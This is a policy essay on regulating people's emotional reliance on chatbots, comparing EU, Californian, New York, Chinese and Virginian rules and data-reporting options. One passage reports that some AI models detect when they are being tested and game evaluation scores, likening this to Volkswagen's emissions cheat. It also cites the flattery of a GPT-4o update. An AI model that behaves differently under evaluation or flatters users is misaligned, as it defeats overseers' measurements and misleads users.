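A government can revise more than its rules about a product. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish measures that change which AI capabilities exist and who gets them from measures that reduce the harm once people have them. They expect the first kind to become less effective as training costs fall. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations become able to build a given model, governments can supervise a smaller share of them. Restricting capabilities also blocks good uses.

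"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into three kinds by where it interrupts the path to harm. Avoidance makes the risky use less likely or less attractive than the alternatives, defence keeps the use from causing an initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. The paper's examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and the loss of control to AI decision-makers, but the scheme also fits the office worker quite well. Shorter waits for counselling would give him an alternative to the assistant. A doctor who routinely asked patients whom or what they talk to might discover his reliance on it before he had gone a year without treatment. If he did become severely depressed, good care would be the remedy. None of this depends on the developer, so it would work equally well if he were using an open-weight model at home.

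Adaptation depends on somebody noticing the problem. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work, but they concede that AI's part in a harm is often indirect and hard to detect. Even after the effects of smoking were widely understood, society took decades to act. They also warn that some damage may become permanent before the first cycle is complete. Adaptation can also shift costs to the public, as it would if taxpayers funded counselling for a product's users while the developer kept the subscription revenue.

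### Measures that wear out

In every version of adaptive governance, reviewers rely on some measure of what is happening. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI makes such measures progressively less reliable. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they are being assessed begin to work towards the assessment. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the car's emissions only while the test lasted. An AI model can do something similar without being told to, because developers train and select models on scores, and some models can detect that they are being tested.

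Gasser and colleagues think adaptive governance as usually conceived is undermined when a measure no longer tracks what it was meant to, because reviewers who trust it will adjust the rule in the wrong direction. They want an independent body to keep checking each measure for this problem. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading systems that become hard to tell apart, and scores that improve while real-world results do not. They also propose using several measures that are in tension with one another and giving every major evaluation framework a sunset clause.

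The claim that measures inevitably decay is probably too strong. A factory can't game an air monitor across town, and the EPA changed its particle measures because the science changed. A measure seems to decay faster when the party being assessed can easily influence it. A developer can optimise a benchmark score or a classifier's count of "emotional" messages in an afternoon. It would have much more trouble raising the number of its users who saw a doctor this year without getting more of them to go.

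### A provisional chatbot rule

Suppose a legislature wants general-purpose assistants to suggest a doctor, a counsellor or a friend once a user has confided in them on ten days in a month. Nobody knows whether the suggestion helps, so the legislature makes the rule provisional:

- **Measure:** the share of these users who have put off seeing a doctor in the past three months. An independent institute surveys 1,500 who receive the suggestion and 1,500 from whom the developer withholds it at random.
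- **Threshold:** the rule has passed if the share is at least 2 percentage points lower among those who receive the suggestion.
- **Review date:** the institute publishes its results after 18 months, and the regulator decides within two years.
- **Authority:** the regulator can keep, strengthen or replace the rule. If it does nothing, the rule lapses.

Say that 20% of the users without the suggestion put off seeing a doctor, and that the suggestion cuts this to 16%. The gap measured in the survey will vary by chance, with a standard error of

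√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,500 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 1,500) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points

A useful rule would then fail about 8% of the time, because the survey would show a gap of less than 2 points. If the suggestion did nothing, it would still pass by chance about 9% of the time. If a legislature set the threshold at 4 points, the whole benefit it hoped for, a rule that delivered exactly that benefit would fail in half of all surveys.

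The rule could also fail in ways that a bigger survey wouldn't fix. The developer's software identifies who has confided on ten days, so a user whose conversations it mislabels gets no suggestion and no survey. Users who find the suggestion irritating may move to another assistant. If the institute questions only those who stay, the rule will look better than it is, because the people most reluctant to see a doctor will have left. The institute should follow everyone it started with. The developer may also replace the model in month 20, after the survey but before the decision.

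A missed review deadline ends the rule here, so a company that expects to lose the review has a reason to delay it. When an air quality review is overdue, by contrast, the old limit stays in force. The legislature could likewise keep the rule in force until the review is finished, but then the regulator could keep a useless rule in place by never finishing the review.

Finally, the measure may be accurate but track the wrong harm. The suggestion might lead the office worker to see his doctor but do nothing about the friends he no longer sees. EPA limited all suspended particles for 16 years before it singled out the smaller ones, and the institute might likewise have to ask about something else in its second survey.

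## What laws on chatbots require

Most chatbot laws apply based on a product's features or what its maker says it is for, so many of them don't cover a man who confides in his email software. Few apply based on how people actually use the product, as a rule would if it took effect once someone had confided in an assistant on ten days.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Many duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI from 2024, depend on a system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act calls other predictable uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse", even when nobody breaks a rule or intends harm. The office worker's conversations about his divorce are probably foreseeable misuse if the provider sells his assistant as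 a tool for email, but they fall within its intended purpose if the provider sells it as help with anything.

Only providers of high-risk systems have to plan for foreseeable misuse. Most systems are high-risk only if their intended purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants and assessing what pupils have learned. An AI tutor that a company sells to schools for assessing pupils would be high-risk, and the company would have to plan for pupils getting it to write their answers. The general-purpose assistant that the same pupils use at home would not be high-risk.

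Providers of high-risk systems also have the Act's most demanding duties after release. They must collect data on how the system performs throughout its life and report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Drug regulators need much less evidence to start investigating, since three reports can be enough for a signal.

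The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement matters to the company selling the school tutor, but an ordinary assistant is not high-risk on either timetable. Three other parts of the Act apply to it in December 2026:

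- Since February 2025 the Act has banned some forms of manipulation, and AI that exploits people's age, disability or social situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban on exploitation covers a system's effects as well as its maker's aims. 5Rights' *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal* welcomes it as a protection for children.
- Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as the European Commission confirms in its guidance on the Act, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.
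- Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are not talking to a human, unless this is obvious.

The Act requires very little beyond such duties. The European Commission (2025) cites an estimate, made while it was preparing the law, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, though several general laws might cover them. The consumer organisation BEUC calls the Act's safeguards "feeble" in a chapter heading of *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026).

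### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The rules for general-purpose models come closest to covering uses that nobody designed, because they apply regardless of a model's purpose. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as training the leading assistants probably did. Systemic risk includes foreseeable, large-scale harm to public health. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce such risks, and report serious incidents. Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* interprets these requirements as a duty to test for effects on mental health.

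Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must always analyse four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes manipulation as a strategic effort aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it doesn't fit a sympathetic assistant talking to one lonely man. Signatories also have to look for other risks to public health, but they judge first which of these are systemic. Emotional dependence could therefore go untested, as it did under OpenAI's release rules in 2024.

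The Code counts serious harm to mental health as a reportable incident. A developer might therefore report a suicide in which its model seemed to play a part, but if a million users each put off seeing a doctor by a few months, there would be no single event to report. The reports go to regulators, who don't have to publish them.

### Companion laws in California and New York

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that responds in a human-like way and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Many general-purpose assistants seem to fit this definition, whatever their makers intended. The law exempts bots "used only for" productivity, customer service and similar tasks. Under a literal reading, an email assistant loses the exemption once people confide in it, because they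 no longer use it only for productivity. A court might instead decide that the exemption covers any product sold for office work.

Operators must maintain a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

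SB 243 also yields some evidence. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. But the law doesn't require them to report how many users they have. Suppose an operator makes 100,000 referrals one year and 150,000 the next, while its users increase from 10 million to 20 million. Referrals have risen by half, but the number per thousand users has fallen from 10 to 7.5. Even with user counts, readers couldn't tell whether the rate fell because a smaller share of users were in crisis or because the software missed more of those who were.

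New York's law, in force since November 2025, depends more on the maker's purpose. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things together: remembering earlier conversations, asking emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems that makers design and market primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. The office worker's email assistant would probably fall outside the definition and also qualify for the exemption. A developer could take a borderline product outside the law by removing the unprompted questions.

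Where the New York law applies, operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. They must also remind all users, including adults, that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. A user who talks for forty minutes every night would never see the three-hour reminder. Operators don't have to send the state regular reports.

### China's rules and the first withdrawals

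China introduced rules on human-like AI services on July 15, 2026. Yang (2026) describes them in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, an article in the state-run *Beijing Review*. They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude tools for customer service, work, education and research. Although the type of service determines whether the rules apply, some duties depend on how each person uses it. Providers must display an alert when someone shows signs of excessive dependence, and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. They must also intervene in crises and let people leave without trying to keep them talking.

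Companies have to measure dependence in some way to meet these duties, so the rules should lead them to create internal records. Outsiders would learn little from these records unless the companies or the government published results. The rules also leave a gap by excluding work tools, which people may confide in too.

Yang reports that three major platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, went further than displaying alerts and announced that they were suspending customisable agents, including romantic companions and recreations of dead people. Users had been able to set an agent's personality, rules and field of expertise, so the suspensions may also have removed agents that people used for work or study. The companies probably found it safer to withdraw the feature than to judge which users were dependent on it. If so, requiring companies to monitor users can have the same effect as banning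 the feature.

Yang does not report how users of the suspended agents reacted. The grief that followed OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o suggests that some were distressed, but Chinese users may have responded differently. They could also have asked an ordinary chatbot to play the same character, in which case the suspensions would have affected which chatbot they confided in more than how much they confided.

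Researchers could test whether the suspensions help children by repeating a survey that Yang cites. In 2025, the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed over 8,500 minors, and more than a fifth said they wanted to talk only to AI. A similar share in 2027 would suggest that the suspensions had done little for children, though a lower share could have other causes.

### The proposed KIDS Act

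The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, dated September 17, 2026, is not yet law but would regulate chatbots' features directly. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 would require providers to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Article 14 covers both AI companions and general conversational chatbots, so a maker would gain little by calling a companion an assistant. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

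*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) points out that the duties would apply unless the provider had established that a user was over 18. If the office worker refused an age check, he would get the version of the assistant meant for children. If he passed it, he would lose the new protections, even though he would still be vulnerable because of his divorce.

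Providers would have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards. This could yield valuable evidence, but Roeingh asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time, or distinguish dependency from ordinary attachment. In the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, people took weeks to become attached, so a provider that tested a single conversation would probably find nothing. Micro and small enterprises would not have to monitor risks after release, even though a company with a few dozen employees can run a chatbot for millions of people.

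By default, chatbots would also be unable to use what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next. The chatbot may miss the danger if it forgets the first conversation, but remembering it may make the chatbot seem more like a friend. The evidence for limiting memory is also thin. Limiting it made little difference to most outcomes in the British trial, though that doesn't settle the question because the trial lasted a month and included no children.

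The table sets out what brings a product under each law.

| Law | What it depends on | Would it cover confiding in an email assistant? | Evidence it yields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose | No | Monitoring data and incident reports |
| EU AI Act, largest models | The model's capabilities and reach | Only if the developer treats dependence as a systemic risk | Risk assessments and incident reports, mostly for regulators |
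| California's SB 243 | Capabilities, with an exemption based on use | Possibly | A published yearly count of crisis referrals |
| New York's law | Purpose and three features | Probably not | No regular reports |
| China's rules | The service offered, then each user's behaviour | Probably not, because they exclude work tools | Companies' own records of dependence |
| KIDS Act (proposed) | Features and the user's age | Yes, if it counts as a general chatbot and the user may be a minor | Risk assessments and monitoring after release |

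### Bans and age checks for minors

Some politicians want to restrict access as well as features. Members of the European Parliament proposed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, unless parents agree to earlier use, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The British government plans an age limit for chatbots that simulate sexual relationships. It would also restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on other chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*. The KIDS Act is more lenient and would let children under 13 use chatbots through tools their parents control, though it would generally bar them from holding social media accounts.

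Ambrose (2026) opposes bans and universal age checks in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. Ambrose argues that legislators are reusing social media policies that have already failed. In Ambrose's view, bans cut children off from chatbots' benefits, and age checks inconvenience adults and require companies to collect more personal information. Ambrose also rejects legal time limits and warns that differing state laws would be hard to comply with.

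Ambrose instead wants Congress to require device makers to offer a "child flag" that parents could switch on once per device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, but adults would not have to prove anything. Ambrose also supports better parental controls, rules on how chatbots respond to suicidal children, and more money for research. The flag would reveal much less about people than an identity check, but it would not protect a child whose parents never switched it on.

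A survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents suggests that relying on parents could be a serious weakness. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, reports that 40% of children aged 11 and 12 said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. If the two groups are comparable, the parents of at least 14 in every 40 weekly users (35%) did not know about this use. Only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to help their children with AI. The same objection applies to the KIDS Act, which also relies on parents to control younger children's access.

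Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. This is probably fewer than 40 children, because only about two sevenths of the sample would have been that age. The survey is therefore better evidence that some young children confide in AI than of how many do. It also found that 50% of teenagers who regularly used AI companions had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of everyone surveyed. Galissaire acknowledges that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

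### Virginia's case for acting on observed risks

After two chatbot bills failed in Virginia in 2026, legislators sent them for study to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), the state legislature's research agency. JCOTS's report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), acknowledges little scientific evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It still recommends a law, because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies have not shown enough commitment to voluntarily proving their products safe. Hendrix (2026) interviews JCOTS's chief policy analyst, Kira Allmann, in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*.

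JCOTS bases this partly on experience with social media. It concludes that companies' voluntary promises mostly failed there, that scientific evidence alone did not produce timely solutions, and that a lack of public data delayed action. The last point is the most persuasive, because waiting for better evidence makes sense only if someone is collecting it, and companies hold most of the data on chatbots. But this is a much more direct argument for requiring companies to disclose data than for restricting what they sell.

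The documented tragedies are warning signs, but JCOTS can't calculate from them how often such harm occurs. It reports, for example, that the New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year. A legislature might reasonably require a crisis procedure on that evidence, because it costs little and the possible harm is irreversible. The evidence for banning chatbot companionship is much weaker, since the trials found no large average effect and some users may benefit.

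JCOTS found harm among adults as well as minors, and saw no meaningful policy distinction between companion chatbots and other chatbots that people use for companionship. In the British survey, too, far more people had turned to general-purpose AI for support than to products designed for it, so a law limited to companion products would miss most of this use. A law limited to children would not cover adults such as the office worker.

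States have a political reason to focus on children. A White House executive order discouraged them from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS reports that several states focused on children for that reason. In the first seven months of 2026, legislators in more than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills, and 16 states passed one. Ten of the new laws had specific provisions for minors.

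JCOTS recommends that a Virginia law target design features rather than content, reduce extreme harms for all users, and give people privacy-protecting defaults that they can change. It also wants the legislature to review the law's effects after passing it. Ambrose and JCOTS both want more research and some protection for suicidal children. They disagree about sycophancy, which JCOTS lists among the design features linked to risk and Ambrose warns lawmakers not to scapegoat. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o supports JCOTS on this point, because even OpenAI considered the update's flattery serious enough to withdraw it.

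### What regulators can't see

Companies, too, often lack the evidence a regulator would need to settle such disagreements. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) examined current practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers.

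Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether it runs reliably, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, how people interact with it, and what large-scale effects it has. The office worker's assistant could pass in the first four, since it works, stays online, has not been attacked, and breaks no law. His problem would appear only in data on how people interact with it or on its wider effects.

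Companies seem to know least about their users and how those users interact with a system. The workshops and papers identified gaps in understanding who uses a system, what they intend, and how using it changes their behaviour. One participant said that whether the users are children, doctors or people in elder care "changes the stakes". Human interaction made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest this may mean that researchers have neglected it, but the comparison is rough because it partly reflects who came to the workshops.

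Reporting systems also have gaps. Workshop participants complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents, that it is unclear where to report a model's bad behaviour, and that monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. One of the papers raises the question of how an incident system could capture a harm that is spread across thousands of people and may not be observable in any one of them. Dependence on a chatbot could be such a harm.

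### What data governments could demand

Stein and colleagues list kinds of data that governments could request from AI companies, with the drawbacks of each. The table applies four of their suggestions to emotional reliance.

| Data | What a regulator could learn | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of users | The denominator for any count of harms | Too coarse to show what people do |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy | Whether an undesigned use is spreading | May reveal commercial opportunities to rivals |
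| Chat logs, with users' consent | How the assistant responds over months | People who agree to share may differ from others |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | How often the company acts on misuse | Companies may look less hard for misuse |

A regulator would learn almost nothing about the office worker from the fourth, because the company has no reason to refuse his requests or close his account. The second is the most useful in his case, provided the company counts people as well as messages. A regulator could ask how many adults and children confided in an assistant on at least ten days in a month, and whether the number changed after the company updated the model.

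Governments can ask companies to share data voluntarily, which is quick and flexible, but Stein and colleagues warn that the companies on the best terms with government may then supply most of it. A legislature can instead make reporting compulsory. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, for example, lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys. The office also receives aggregated data from payment companies, so it can follow spending without seeing individual purchases. A chatbot company could similarly report monthly totals without handing over any conversations.

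These totals would leave out people who run open-weight models at home. Stein and colleagues suggest surveys of the public, which could cover those users. Researchers could also ask respondents whether they had put off seeing a doctor, which usage totals can't show.

Compulsory reporting gives companies a reason to find fewer problems. Stein and colleagues raise this about misuse, but it applies equally to dependence. A company that had to report its number of emotionally dependent users could halve the figure by raising the threshold at which its classifier counts someone as dependent, without helping anyone. A regulator could discourage this by giving every company the same set of human-labelled test conversations and publishing how many cases each company's classifier missed.
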